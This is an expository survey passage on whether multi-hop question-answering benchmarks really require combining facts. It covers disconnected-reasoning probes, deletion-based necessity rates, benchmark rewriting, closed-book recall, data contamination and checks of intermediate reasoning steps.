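Min and colleagues removed a needed paragraph and tested graduate students, who kept 94% of their score. Researchers can run the same test on any model, including models that read several paragraphs at once.

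### The DiRe probe

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?*, built a probe on this idea and named it DiRe, for disconnected reasoning. Let C be the paragraphs supplied with a question and F the gold paragraphs among them. The probe divides F into two groups, F₁ and F₂, neither of them empty, and runs the model M twice:

(a₁, s₁) = M(question; C without F₂)

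(a₂, s₂) = M(question; C without F₁)

Here a is the model's answer and s is its confidence in it. The probe keeps the answer with the higher confidence. If this answer is correct for at least one way of dividing F, the model can answer the question by disconnected reasoning, because neither run had all the gold paragraphs and no information passed between the runs.

The paper's example asks which country gained independence when the cold war started. One supporting fact dates the start of the cold war to 1947, and another dates India's independence to the same year. Without the cold war fact, a model can still answer "India", since no other fact in the text mentions a country becoming independent at a particular time. If the India fact is removed instead, the model has no good candidate, and its answer should have low confidence. The probe therefore keeps "India", although the model never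 used the year from one fact to find the other.

For supporting facts, the probe merges the lists from the two runs. The model can find the cold war fact in one run because nothing else mentions the cold war, and the India fact in the other, so the merged list is perfect.

A set of n gold paragraphs can be divided into two non-empty groups in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways, which gives 1 split for two paragraphs, 3 for three and 7 for four. The probe has to try every split because a model may connect some of the facts but not others. If a model uses fact A to find fact B but picks fact C independently, only the split that puts A and B in one group and C in the other will show this.

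For each question, Trivedi and colleagues also took the lower of the model's scores on the probe and the ordinary question, so that a lucky answer on the probe wouldn't count if the model got the ordinary question wrong. A model trained on complete lists of paragraphs might fail the probe just because a missing paragraph is unfamiliar, so they ran it without extra training, after training on 1% of the probe's examples, and after training on 5%. The results hardly differed, and they reported the average.

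#### How much of the score came from connecting facts

XLNet, a pretrained language model from 2019, had an answer F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA. According to the probe, it could get 54.4 of these points by disconnected reasoning, which means finding answers without combining the paragraphs, so only 17.5 came from connecting facts. The much simpler recurrent baseline scored 60.2 and got about as many points from connecting facts as XLNet did. On the combined score for answers and supporting paragraphs, XLNet was 14 points ahead of the baseline, but only 3 of those points came from connecting facts.

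The 17.5 is a rough estimate. It may be too low, because the probe counts a question as disconnected whenever the model could answer it without connecting the facts, even if the model does connect them when it has both. It may also be too high, because a model can fail when a paragraph is missing for reasons unrelated to the reasoning. To check the probe, Trivedi and colleagues ran it on a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time and so can't connect facts across paragraphs. As expected, its score on the probe was almost the same as its ordinary score.

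### The sufficiency test

A model that doesn't connect facts also has trouble detecting that one is missing. If the fact about the Cold War is removed, such a model may use the next best match, a fact about a war that started in 1950, and still answer "India" without checking whether 1950 matches 1947.

Trivedi and colleagues used this weakness to make HotpotQA harder. They turned each question into three versions. Two of them each lack one gold paragraph, and the third lacks a random distractor, so that all three have the same length. The system has to judge for each version whether the text is sufficient. One wrong judgement earns zero points for all three, and otherwise the system gets its usual answer score on the complete version. (A question with n gold paragraphs has 2ⁿ − 1 versions. MuSiQue-Full later used a simpler scheme, with one answerable and one unanswerable version.)

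XLNet was trained directly on the probe's examples to measure how well a model could score without connecting facts. It reached an F1 of 59.8 on ordinary HotpotQA and 40.7 with the sufficiency test. The one-paragraph XLNet fell from 67.4 to 44.1. The sufficiency test also limited models that don't connect facts more than Jiang and Bansal's added fake paragraphs did. On the combined score for answers and supporting sentences, such a model reached 47 with the fake paragraphs, 36 with the sufficiency test, and 33 with both.

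Trivedi and colleagues checked whether scores had dropped only because three versions of each question were scored together. They made three copies of each question, removed a different random distractor from each, and required a correct answer on all three. Scores barely changed, so the drop came from having to judge whether the context was sufficient.

But 40.7 is still a high score for a model that doesn't connect facts. It can often judge whether the paragraphs are sufficient by checking separately for one about the start of the Cold War and one about a country's independence. If both are there, it answers "sufficient" without comparing the years.

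Incomplete evidence can also be used in training. In *Robustifying Multi-hop Question Answering through Pseudo-Evidentiality Training*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a model not to be confident on three kinds of insufficient text: the answer sentence alone, that sentence among irrelevant paragraphs, and one gold paragraph with a distractor. When the model read one paragraph at a time, its F1 on HotpotQA was 32.61, compared with 68.65 for an ordinary one-paragraph model. When it read paragraphs in pairs, it scored 68.08, so it had learned to rely on having both paragraphs.

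Lee and colleagues also removed every HotpotQA development question on which the one-paragraph model got at least one word of the answer right. This left 1,653 of 7,405 questions (22%). Their best model scored 70.21 on the full set and 44.57 on the remaining questions. The one-paragraph model probably guessed some of the removed questions correctly by luck, especially the yes/no questions, and some of the remaining questions may have faulty reference answers, so 22% is not the true share of multi-hop questions.

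### DiRe scores of the three benchmarks

The probe can also be used to compare datasets. Researchers train a strong model on the probe's examples and measure how well it does when no single run includes all the gold paragraphs. A high DiRe score means that the dataset's questions are easy to answer without connecting facts. In their MuSiQue paper, Trivedi and colleagues did this for all three benchmarks, using about 20,000 training questions from each and the system that first selects paragraphs and then answers from them.

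| F1 | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiRe score, answers | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |
| DiRe score, supporting paragraphs | 93.0 | 98.5 | 63.4 |
| Same type of system with all the paragraphs, answers | 74.9 | 79.5 | 47.3 |

MuSiQue's DiRe answer score is about 26 points lower than 2WikiMultihopQA's and 31 lower than HotpotQA's. The DiRe scores are 3 to 6 points higher than those of the one-paragraph models on the same benchmarks, which makes sense because the model in the DiRe probe reads several paragraphs, though never all the gold ones.

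MuSiQue's lead looks smaller after accounting for its low overall scores. Without connecting facts, a system could get 92% of its normal score on HotpotQA and 80% on both 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. Part of MuSiQue's advantage in the first row therefore comes from its questions being harder overall for 2021 models. However, the probe uses the best result over all splits, so MuSiQue's three- and four-hop questions give a model more chances to succeed than HotpotQA's two-hop questions.

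### The Behavioral Necessity Rate

In September 2026, Tao and colleagues applied the same logic to three current models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. They removed the evidence for one hop at a time and asked the question again. Their measure, the Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR), is the share of these deletions that cost the model a correct answer:

BNR = (1/N) × Σᵢ [ (1/hᵢ) × Σⱼ (1 − Dᵢⱼ) ]

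N is the number of questions that the model answers correctly with the full text, and only these questions count. hᵢ is the number of hops in question i. Dᵢⱼ is 1 if the model still answers question i correctly without the evidence for hop j, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model answers a three-hop question correctly, still gets it right after two of the three deletions, and fails after the other. Its rate for this question is (0 + 0 + 1)/3 = 1/3. If it also answers a two-hop question correctly but fails after either deletion, its rate for that question is 1, and the average over both questions is 2/3. Pooling the five deletions would give 3/5. Averaging within each question first keeps questions with more hops from counting more than those with fewer.

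Tao and colleagues used 790 questions from MuSiQue, 300 each from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, and 300 from FalseCoTQA, which adds false chains to MuSiQue. They also used 300 of the HotpotQA questions to which Bhuiya and colleagues had added plausible false paragraphs. As a control, they removed background text of similar length. A second language model judged whether the answers were correct. The table gives percentages averaged over the three models.

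| Questions | BNR | Correct with full text | Correct after control deletion | Correct without one hop's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.6 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 17.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 |
| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 |
| FalseCoTQA | 43.5 | 63.8 | 59.9 | 36.3 |
| HotpotQA with plausible distractors | 48.9 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 |

The control deletion hardly changed the scores on the three standard benchmarks, so the losses in the last column are due to the missing evidence, not the shorter text. On MuSiQue, the models lost 2% to 3% of their correct answers after a control deletion, so a few points of the 27.4% may be ordinary instability. The three models had similar rates, ranging from 25.2% to 28.9% on MuSiQue and from 15.6% to 17.2% on HotpotQA.

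#### Even the last hop was often unnecessary

These rates are lower than the usual kind of shortcut would produce. In the Lomako question, a reader can skip the paragraph on the reserve but still needs the one on the bonobo. If every HotpotQA question were like this, only one of the two deletions would destroy the answer, and the rate would be 50%. The actual rate is 16.6%, so the break rates for the two hops add up to about 33%. Even if every failure came from losing the last hop, the answer survived that loss in at least two thirds of cases.

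The same calculation for MuSiQue, with its mix of two, three and four hops, gives a rate of 41% for a model that always needs the last hop and never needs the others. The measured rate is 27.4%, so at least about a quarter of the answers must have survived the loss of the last hop's paragraph. Skipping the early hops can't explain this, so the models must have got the final fact from somewhere else.

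### Where the missing facts came from

#### Remembered facts

A model may have learned the missing fact in training. Tao and colleagues instructed the models to output only the answer, with no option to reply that the text was insufficient. This made such knowledge more likely to affect the results, because a model that would normally point out the gap had to answer anyway.

A model can rely on a remembered fact and still do multi-hop reasoning. Suppose it knows that the cold war started in 1947 and uses this to choose India from several newly independent countries. It has connected a fact from memory with one from the text, but a deletion test will count the hop as skipped. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that their probe would "unfairly penalize" such a model. They expected the sufficiency test to be fairer, because a model that connects facts should also be better at noticing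 when one is missing from the text.

Memory probably isn't the whole explanation either. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a language model to judge whether a text contains enough information to answer a question. On MuSiQue, HotpotQA and a third benchmark, the large models of 2024 answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the text was insufficient. Joren and colleagues believe knowledge from training explains most of this, but after they removed the questions that models could answer without any text, the models still gave many correct answers.

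#### Other evidence in the text

A question may still be answerable after a needed paragraph is removed, because another paragraph may contain the missing fact. Trivedi and colleagues checked this for HotpotQA by asking crowd workers whether a random distractor could replace one of the gold paragraphs. They found that it could in 2 of 115 cases (1.7%). One of these questions asks whether Greg Costikyan, a game designer, had the same profession as John Dolmayan. If the paragraph on Dolmayan is missing, a distractor on the rock band System of a Down still lists him as its drummer, which is enough to answer "no".

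Each HotpotQA question has eight distractors. If each distractor has a 1.7% chance of replacing a gold paragraph, about 13% of questions have at least one replacement. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on two cases.

Tao and colleagues removed a whole gold paragraph in MuSiQue, but in HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA they removed only the sentences marked as supporting facts under one title. The rest of that paragraph stayed and may repeat the fact or strongly hint at it, so the rates for these two benchmarks are probably too low compared with MuSiQue's.

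MuSiQue-Full uses a stricter deletion, because its unanswerable versions contain no paragraph with the answer to the chosen sub-question. Lei and Liu (2026), in *SELD*, gave the answerable and unanswerable versions to four small open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. When a model had answered a question correctly, it gave the same answer to the unanswerable version 18.3% to 22.4% of the time. In Tao and colleagues' test, models still gave roughly 73% of their correct MuSiQue answers after a deletion. The stricter deletion may explain part of the difference, but Tao and colleagues' models are also much stronger and have memorized more facts.

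In some questions, the deleted paragraph may never have contained the needed fact, like the one on Rakel Dink in 2WikiMultihopQA. Removing such a paragraph would not be expected to change the answer. Joren and colleagues' judge rated the text insufficient to answer 55.4% of 500 MuSiQue questions, although MuSiQue supplies all the gold paragraphs. The judge matched human labels on 93% of a separate set of 115 examples, so the true share may differ, but it is unlikely to be close to zero.

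#### Guesses from the remaining text

A model can also guess. Joren and colleagues list yes/no questions and questions with few options, such as "Which band has more members, Chvrches or Goodbye Mr. Mackenzie?", where a guess is right about half the time. In a chain question, the model can look for the only paragraph that fits the last step, as in the Lomako example.

Other cases fall between guessing and reasoning. One HotpotQA question asks who first voiced the character whose series includes the video game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The text describes the game and mentions that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, but doesn't state that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. A person would make the same small inference from the title.

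Random guessing alone can't explain the rates on comparison questions. A model that loses one of two birth dates and then picks at random would be wrong half the time, for a BNR of 50%. The overall BNR for 2WikiMultihopQA, where about half the questions are comparisons, is 17.0%. The models must have known many of the dates, found them elsewhere, or guessed much better than chance from the remaining date.

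#### Needed evidence and used evidence

If a model's answer stays the same after evidence is deleted, the model didn't need that evidence, but it may still have used it when it was there. Lei and Liu tested this on 2,414 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. They removed either a supporting sentence or another sentence of exactly the same length from the same paragraph, and looked at the cases where the answer stayed the same both times.

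They then compared the scores the model gives every possible next word just before it starts to answer. In 82.7% of these cases, removing the supporting sentence changed the scores more than removing the other one did. If the supporting sentence had made no difference, this would have happened about half the time. The evidence therefore affected the models even when they could answer without it. Tao and colleagues also distinguish between using evidence and needing it, and note that BNR doesn't measure whether a model internally used a hop.

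### Rebuilding MuSiQue

Tao and colleagues then rewrote the 790 MuSiQue questions so that each hop would be necessary, and called the method REALHOP. It makes three changes:

1. It replaces the people, places and things in the question, the facts and the answer with invented ones. In the paper's example, a man named Alan Reed becomes Evan Hale, the manuscript *River Notes* becomes *Winter Letters*, and the North Museum becomes the Harbor Museum.
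2. It splits some facts into two statements that are useful only together. Instead of stating that the manuscript *Winter Letters* is on display at the Harbor Museum, the text lists the manuscript as entry E7 in a catalogue and, separately, gives the Harbor Museum as the venue for entry E7. This applies to at least half of the hops, always including the last one.
3. It adds complete rival chains that lead to wrong answers. Suppose a question asks where the manuscript by Evan Hale's son is on display. The son wrote *Winter Letters*, but the text also mentions a nephew who wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is at the West Museum. A reader who looks only for a museum with a manuscript now has two candidates and needs the family relationship to choose.

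Language models write the new sentences, and the program adds them to the existing paragraphs. The original text stays as background, but it can't reveal the new answers because it is about people and places with different names.

Across the three models, the average BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%. The models still answered 68.5% to 83.5% of the new questions correctly with the full text. The questions that remained answerable might have been those that never had a shortcut, so Tao and colleagues also compared BNR on only the questions that each model answered correctly in both versions. It still rose by 67 to 70 points.

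About two thirds of the wrong answers on the new questions exactly matched the end of a rival chain, which suggests that the models erred by choosing a rival chain, not because the text was garbled. Human annotators checked 100 of the questions and accepted 98. In the other two, a pronoun referred to the wrong person.

A rate of 94.4% shows that the models could rarely recover from a missing hop, but it doesn't prove that they worked through the hops in order. A model that merely picks the most complete chain will usually fail too, because a deletion can break the true chain and leave a rival chain complete. Such a model would also struggle to answer correctly with the full text, where both chains are complete, so high accuracy together with high BNR is stronger evidence than high BNR alone.

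#### Which changes mattered

To see which changes raised the rate, Tao and colleagues built several versions of 73 MuSiQue questions. They started with 80 and removed 7 faulty ones. One of those asked for the child of Mahmoud Mirza's father, and all nine models they tried answered "Mahmoud Mirza", which is true but not the reference answer. A strict rival chain differs from the true chain only at the hop it is meant to protect, while a flexible one may differ at a later hop instead. The figures are averages over the three current models.

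| Version of the questions | Correct with full text | BNR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.9 | 23.3 |
| Invented names and split facts | 93.0 | 57.9 |
| The same, with flexible rivals | 89.8 | 85.2 |
| The same, with strict rivals | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| The same, with both kinds of rival | 82.8 | 91.3 |

About half of the increase came from the invented names and split facts, and the other half from the rival chains. With invented names, a model can't have memorised the answer, so it should almost always need the last hop. That alone would give a rate of about 41% for this sample. The measured rate was 57.9%, which implies that the models needed the earlier hops in only about 29% of cases. In the rest, they presumably found the answer from the remaining text, as a reader can in the Lomako question. With both kinds of rival chain, the same calculation implies that the models needed the earlier hops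 in about 85% of cases.

The experiment can therefore separate guessing from the other explanations fairly well, because only the rival chains target guessing. It can't separate remembered facts from other evidence in the text, because invented names make both useless. A distractor about the real person, for example, no longer helps with a question about the invented one. The facts were also split in the same step, which may have raised the rate too. Changing only the names would separate the two effects, and asking the original questions without any text would show how many answers the models remember.

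The order of the changes may also matter. Tao and colleagues had no version with rival chains and real names. The closest is the set of HotpotQA questions with plausible distractors, where the rate was 48.9%, about three times that of ordinary HotpotQA. That is still far below 91.3%, which suggests that rival chains aren't enough when a model can remember the facts, but the two sets contain different questions.

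### Why MuSiQue's lead shrank

In 2021, MuSiQue's DiRe score was 26 to 31 points better than those of the other two benchmarks. In 2026, its BNR was only 10 to 11 points better. The two measures use different scales, so the smaller lead doesn't directly measure how much protection MuSiQue has lost. Even so, MuSiQue's makers removed questions with skippable hops, so its BNR should be better than 27.4%.

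The biggest change is in the models, which are now much stronger than Longformer-Large, the model MuSiQue's filter relied on, and have memorized many more facts. A model doesn't need the text to supply a fact it has memorized, no matter how carefully the question was built.

The measurement also affects the comparison. When a model needs only the last hop, BNR is lower for longer questions (1/2 for two hops, 1/3 for three and 1/4 for four), which lowers MuSiQue's rate. But the milder deletions in HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA probably lowered their rates too, making MuSiQue's lead look larger. Deleting whole paragraphs in all three benchmarks and reporting two-hop questions separately would remove both effects.

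## Tests without any text: answers recalled from training

A model that still answers correctly after one paragraph is removed may have remembered the missing fact or guessed it from the remaining text. A closed-book test gives the model only the question, so it has to answer from memory or guess from the wording. Scores on this test have risen steeply. On HotpotQA, the question-only model of 2021 had an F1 of 19.6, even though it had trained on 20,000 of the benchmark's questions. In 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reached 53.2.

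Current models are far larger than the BART model of 2021, and the questions in all three benchmarks are about facts from Wikipedia, which is part of language models' training data. HotpotQA's hand-picked bridge pages also tend to be about well-known subjects, which many other texts cover. The questions have been public for years, and anyone can download the development sets used in most of the recent studies, including the answers.

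A benchmark is contaminated when its questions appear in training text. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a paper on a tool for finding exact word sequences in internet-scale text, lists four causes. The test's makers may have taken its material from the web, the test may have been copied into other quizzes, papers and blogs may have printed entries as examples, or the same text may have been online by coincidence. In a large majority of the contaminated entries, both the question and the answer appeared word for word. Printed examples are certainly a problem here, since the Lomako question and its answer have been in print since 2019.

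A model that has read about Namibia's presidents can answer MuSiQue's question about them without having seen the question, and a search for copied wording won't detect this. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of search agents, calls this "intrinsic knowledge dependence" and points out that the usual contamination checks can't detect it either.

### Three ways to be right without the text

MuSiQue's question asks who succeeded the first President of Namibia. A model could arrive at "Hifikepunye Pohamba" in any of these ways:

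1. It has seen the question together with its answer and repeats the answer.
2. It remembers that Sam Nujoma was the first President and that Pohamba succeeded Nujoma, and combines the two facts.
3. It has often seen "Namibia", "President" and "Pohamba" close together and outputs the name that fits best, without working out who came first.

Of the three ways to answer without the supplied text, only combining remembered facts is multi-hop reasoning. A closed-book score counts correct answers from all three, along with lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers.

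### Closed-book scores next to scores with text

In *GRASP*, Jenkins, Vinayak and Hu (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash 1,000 questions from each benchmark, once without any text and once with their system, which splits the question and searches a pool of paragraphs. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on the same questions, without text and with their own search system. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (2026), a paper on attacks against search agents, reports the accuracy of Qwen3-Max and GLM-5.1 with and without external knowledge.

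| Model and measure | HotpotQA, no text | HotpotQA, with text | 2WikiMultihopQA, no text | 2WikiMultihopQA, with text | MuSiQue, no text | MuSiQue, with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max, accuracy | 74 | 92 | 52 | 79 | 25 | 90 |
| GLM-5.1, accuracy | 70 | 92 | 53 | 74 | 30 | 82 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, F1 | 53.2 | 77.2 | 49.0 | 82.5 | 29.1 | 65.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, F1 | 39.7 | 77.4 | 28.8 | 73.4 | 21.7 | 57.2 |

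All four models can answer a much larger share of HotpotQA than of MuSiQue from memory. Qwen3-Max got 74% of the HotpotQA questions right from memory and only 8% wrong with external knowledge, so it must have answered at least 66% correctly both times. That means it could give at least 72% of its correct answers without any text. On MuSiQue, the same calculation puts that share between 17% and 28%. The drops in accuracy without external knowledge show that it matters on all three benchmarks, as *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* argues, but it matters much less on HotpotQA. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) reports a similar closed-book result for HotpotQA, a correctness of 0.67 when the model had to give its best guess.

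The 2WikiMultihopQA scores are harder to interpret because guessing at random between two answers on the comparison questions alone would score about 23 points. GPT-4o-mini's exact match was 23.1. This is not evidence that the model recalled any answers, though it may have recalled some and declined to guess others.

Giving a model retrieved text can lower its score. With one search per question, Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 of 42.0 on 2WikiMultihopQA, 7 points lower than with no text. For a chain question, one search often finds the first paragraph but not the second. A model with incomplete text probably doesn't give an answer that it would have given from memory.

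#### Remembered questions or remembered facts

The scores don't directly show whether the models remember whole questions or separate facts, but the gap between the benchmarks is some evidence for separate facts. If the models had memorised the published question files, MuSiQue, which has been public since 2021, should be about as easy for them as HotpotQA.

If a model can recall each fact with probability p, independently of the others, and always combines them correctly, it answers a k-hop question with probability p^k. Given the mix of two-, three- and four-hop questions in MuSiQue's development set, Qwen3-Max's 25% and GLM-5.1's 30% both correspond to a p of about 0.6. Qwen3-Max's 74% on HotpotQA would require a p of 0.86, which is plausible because HotpotQA's subjects are better known and many of its questions need only one fact. The argument is rough, because HotpotQA has been public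 for three years longer than MuSiQue and memorised questions could account for part of the gap.

#### Memory when the text is there

A model that scores well closed-book may not rely on memory when it has the text. Kim and colleagues tested this on 634 MuSiQue questions with reliable annotations by requiring their system to ground each answer in a document. Its F1 was 61.7 with this rule and 61.9 without it, so GPT-4o-mini's memory seems to have added little, though the rule can't exclude an answer that the model remembered and then found a document for. When GPT-5 rewrote the sub-questions for the search, however, it often filled in bridge entities that no search had found.

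### Guessing from names that occur together

A test of how well models combine remembered facts has to rule out guesses based on familiar names. Sohee Yang (not the Yang of the HotpotQA paper), Kassner and colleagues did this in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024), using unfinished sentences for the model to complete. One sentence asks for the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to recall 1984, then the United States. But Johansson is American, so a model may have seen her name next to "United States" many times, or it may pick the United States just because it is a common answer when a sentence asks for a country.

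They removed such cases in four steps:

1. They chose pairs of well-known facts from Wikidata whose combination rarely appears in ordinary text. They dropped pairs that another simple fact connects, as Johansson's country of birth does here, and those where the name reveals the bridge, as "University of Washington" does.
2. They searched about 4.8 billion documents from six public training collections and dropped every question whose starting name and answer occurred in the same document. This cut roughly 100,000 questions to 7,232.
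3. They gave each model the sentence with the starting name removed ("In the year the person was born, ..."). If the model still gave the right answer, they excluded the question for that model.
4. They counted only questions for which the model knew both single facts, and they excluded outputs that spelled out the intermediate step.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did best of the 41 models, correctly answering 8.4% and 7.6% of the remaining questions, respectively. The average score was about three times as high on a similar set without these precautions.

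The two models were right 82.6% and 84.5% of the time when the bridge entity was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located, but only 6.7% and 5.7% of the time when it was a year. Years are the bridge in 6,975 of the 7,232 questions, so the overall scores depend almost entirely on them. The country figures come from at most 166 questions.

An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024), looked for the steps inside the models. It used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. It found substantial evidence that models identify the singer internally, but only moderate evidence that they then use this to find the mother. Larger models were better at the first hop but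 not at the second.

Both studies forbid the model to write out its steps. When GPT-4o was allowed to write them out, it combined the facts correctly in 92.8% of the questions where it knew both, compared with 7.6% when it wasn't. These models are from 2024, but the result shows that a model can do real multi-hop reasoning on remembered facts if it reasons in writing before it answers. A correct answer in the closed-book tests above therefore isn't necessarily a guess.

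A model that answers a two-hop question without any text isn't necessarily reasoning, because it may have seen the question's subject and the answer together in training. Yang, Kassner and colleagues checked an older set of 8,693 two-hop questions about celebrities and found that in 85% of them, the celebrity and the answer occurred together in at least one document of a single public training collection. None of the three benchmarks was checked this way. HotpotQA's bridge questions start from linked articles, which may make such overlap more likely. 2WikiMultihopQA's program makes sure that the paragraph on *La La Land* doesn't mention Bernd Eichinger, the answer to a question about the film, but other texts might mention both. MuSiQue's filter comes closest to such a check, because a model had to fail the first question of each pair without any text. However, that model was Longformer-Large,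 which is much smaller than current large language models and may recall fewer facts.

### Fewer steps than the label claims

In *AgenticRAGTracer*, a benchmark for search agents published in February 2026, You, Yu and Zhang say that the multi-hop labels of existing datasets are often inflated. They say models can frequently answer such questions from internal knowledge or in fewer steps than the label indicates.

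They illustrate the missing steps with a HotpotQA question that asks which White House Chief of Staff, born in 1950, took up the post when Elaine Duke became Secretary of Homeland Security. An agent planned three searches, for Duke's start date, the chief of staff who started then and that person's year of birth. The first search returned the article on Duke, which states that she became acting secretary when John F. Kelly took over as chief of staff, and the agent answered without running the other two. The year of birth is redundant, like the shipbuilding nickname in the Kaiser Ventures question. One example can't show how common such questions are. The closed-book scores and the hand counts of 2019 are much stronger evidence, at least for HotpotQA.

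Their second example, from MuSiQue, shows that the text sometimes lacks information needed for the answer. The question asks for the spouse of the performer of *Green*, an album by Steve Hillage, and the reference answer is Miquette Giraudy. The gold paragraph on Giraudy mentions "her partner Steve Hillage" but not a marriage. A model that can recall information about the couple from training has an advantage over one that relies strictly on the text.

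You et al. built 1,305 questions from Wikipedia articles that the three benchmarks don't use. They discarded every question that a language model could answer without text or with one of the documents removed. On the questions that form chains, GPT-5 with a search tool had an exact match score of 48.4 for two hops, 33.3 for three and 22.6 for four. These results don't show how much memory had inflated scores on the older benchmarks, because the questions differ in other ways too. Like MuSiQue's filter, this one can miss questions that a stronger model could answer from memory. You et al. used GPT-4o-mini for filtering by default, and on MuSiQue without text, GPT-5's F1 was 16 points higher than GPT-4o-mini's.

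### Ways to keep memory out

#### Removing or discounting known questions

*RECON* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, had three models try 1,604 questions without any text, with instructions to abstain if they weren't confident, and dropped each question that at least two of them got right. The final set has 1,414 questions. Applying this rule to HotpotQA with only Qwen3-Max and GLM-5.1 would remove at least 44% of the questions, because the two scored 74% and 70%. The filtering models will score low without text on the questions that remain, which *RECON* acknowledges is a result of the selection and not an independent measurement.

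Jenkins and colleagues keep all the questions but give them different weights. They ask the model each question ten times without text and take r, the share of correct answers. The weight is

w = −log₂ r.

A question that the model always gets right has a weight of 0, so a search system gets no credit for finding text that the model didn't need. A question that the model gets right half the time has a weight of 1, and one that it gets right once in ten tries has a weight of 3.3. The weights adjust a comparison of how much text different systems process for each correct answer. Recomputing them with Claude Sonnet 5 instead of Gemini 3 Flash didn't change the ranking of the systems on MuSiQue.

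#### Changing the facts

Another remedy is to change the facts so that the remembered answer is wrong. MRKE (2024) does this by editing HotpotQA. *CRiT-QA* does something similar with MuSiQue, and models that didn't see its text got no answers right.

The invented facts in *CRiT-QA* lowered scores much more than the invented names that Tao and colleagues put into MuSiQue. This may be because *CRiT-QA* leaves the question unchanged, so a text about Namibia with a fictional first President contradicts what the model knows about Namibia. Tao and colleagues also changed the names in the question, so the model has no memory of them that could conflict with the text. However, they tested newer models, which may be better at following a text.

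*Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (Zhang, Meng and Collier, 2026) reports that all the texts in NeoQA (Glockner et al., 2025) were generated from fictional timelines of events, and that its questions concern entities that take part in several of these events. No model could therefore have learned the answers from Wikipedia. However, Zhang and colleagues also found that the position of the evidence among 18 documents affected small open models much more on MuSiQue than on NeoQA, so the gap between scores on the two benchmarks can't alone measure how much a model recalls from training.

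Using real news from after a model's training would also prevent it from recalling the answers, but only until the next model trains on that news. Fictional texts stay useful longer because nobody else writes about the same people, though later models may train on the dataset itself.

### When recall is a fault

A person answering a question about "the woman who portrayed Corliss Archer" may also know that she was Shirley Temple, and nobody would call that cheating. The crowd workers whose answers produced the benchmarks' human scores could use what they knew. If a test is meant to check whether an assistant gives correct answers, remembering a fact is as good as reading it, and a model that combines two remembered facts has done the multi-hop reasoning.

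Answering from memory is a problem when the answer is supposed to come from the text. A company's internal documents aren't in the training data, so a HotpotQA score that depends on recall is a poor measure of how well a model will combine facts from them. A text can also contradict what the model remembers. HotpotQA's answer for Buddy Hield's team is correct as of October 2017, so a model that remembers a later transfer will be marked wrong if it ignores the paragraph. When Jenkins and colleagues read 50 of their system's wrong answers on MuSiQue, they found that it sometimes overrode the retrieved evidence with its own knowledge.

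Recall is also a problem when comparing search methods, because a model that already knows the answer can give it even when the search fails. This is partly why Kim and colleagues kept GPT-4o-mini as the model that reads the search results.

Memorised questions are a fault whatever the test is for, because knowing the answer to one published question doesn't help a model answer a new one. The same is largely true of guesses from familiar names, which work only when the right answer is the expected one.

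The same benchmark can serve several purposes, so it makes sense to score it in more than one way. *WFM* (2026), a paper on a model for searching and reasoning over Wikipedia-style pages, uses two modes for all three benchmarks. In one, the model may use only the text the search returned and must abstain if this isn't enough. In the other, it may also use its own knowledge.

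## Checks of the intermediate steps

A model that answers "Hifikepunye Pohamba" to MuSiQue's question about Namibia may be unable to identify Sam Nujoma as the first President. One way to check is to ask it who the first President was. Several teams have scored the intermediate steps as well as the final answer and counted how often a model gets the answer right but a step wrong. Unlike the tests that delete evidence, this method leaves the supplied text unchanged.

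The benchmarks provide different annotations for checking intermediate steps. HotpotQA marks the supporting sentences, 2WikiMultihopQA also gives the triples behind each question, and MuSiQue gives each sub-question with its answer and supporting paragraph.

### Marking a sentence or naming the bridge entity

Marking sentences is the weakest check, because a system can mark the right ones without linking them or naming the bridge entity. For the Lomako question, the sub-question "Which animal does the reserve protect?" would require the system to answer "bonobo".

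A supporting sentence can also contain more than the reasoning needs. Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui (2019), in *R4C*, use HotpotQA's question about Mother Love Bone as an example. One marked sentence describes *Return to Olympus* as an album by Malfunkshun and Malfunkshun as a rock band, but only the fact about the band matters. They had crowd workers write out the reasoning for 4,588 HotpotQA questions as short statements, each linking two things by a relation. A program that extracted every relation from the supporting sentences had an F1 of 16.5 against these statements, compared with 75.6 for people. A system can therefore find all the right sentences without knowing which facts in them it needs. (A program that kept only the core of each sentence reached 55.4, partly because the scoring gives credit for similar spelling.)

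2WikiMultihopQA's triples name the bridge entity, and the 2020 baseline scored far lower on producing them than on identifying the supporting sentences. In MuSiQue, the bridge entity is the answer to a sub-question. Finding that answer in a text does not show that the text answers the sub-question. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* found the answer's name in the retrieved text for 59.8% of MuSiQue's sub-questions, but a language model judged that the text answered only 49.1% of them.

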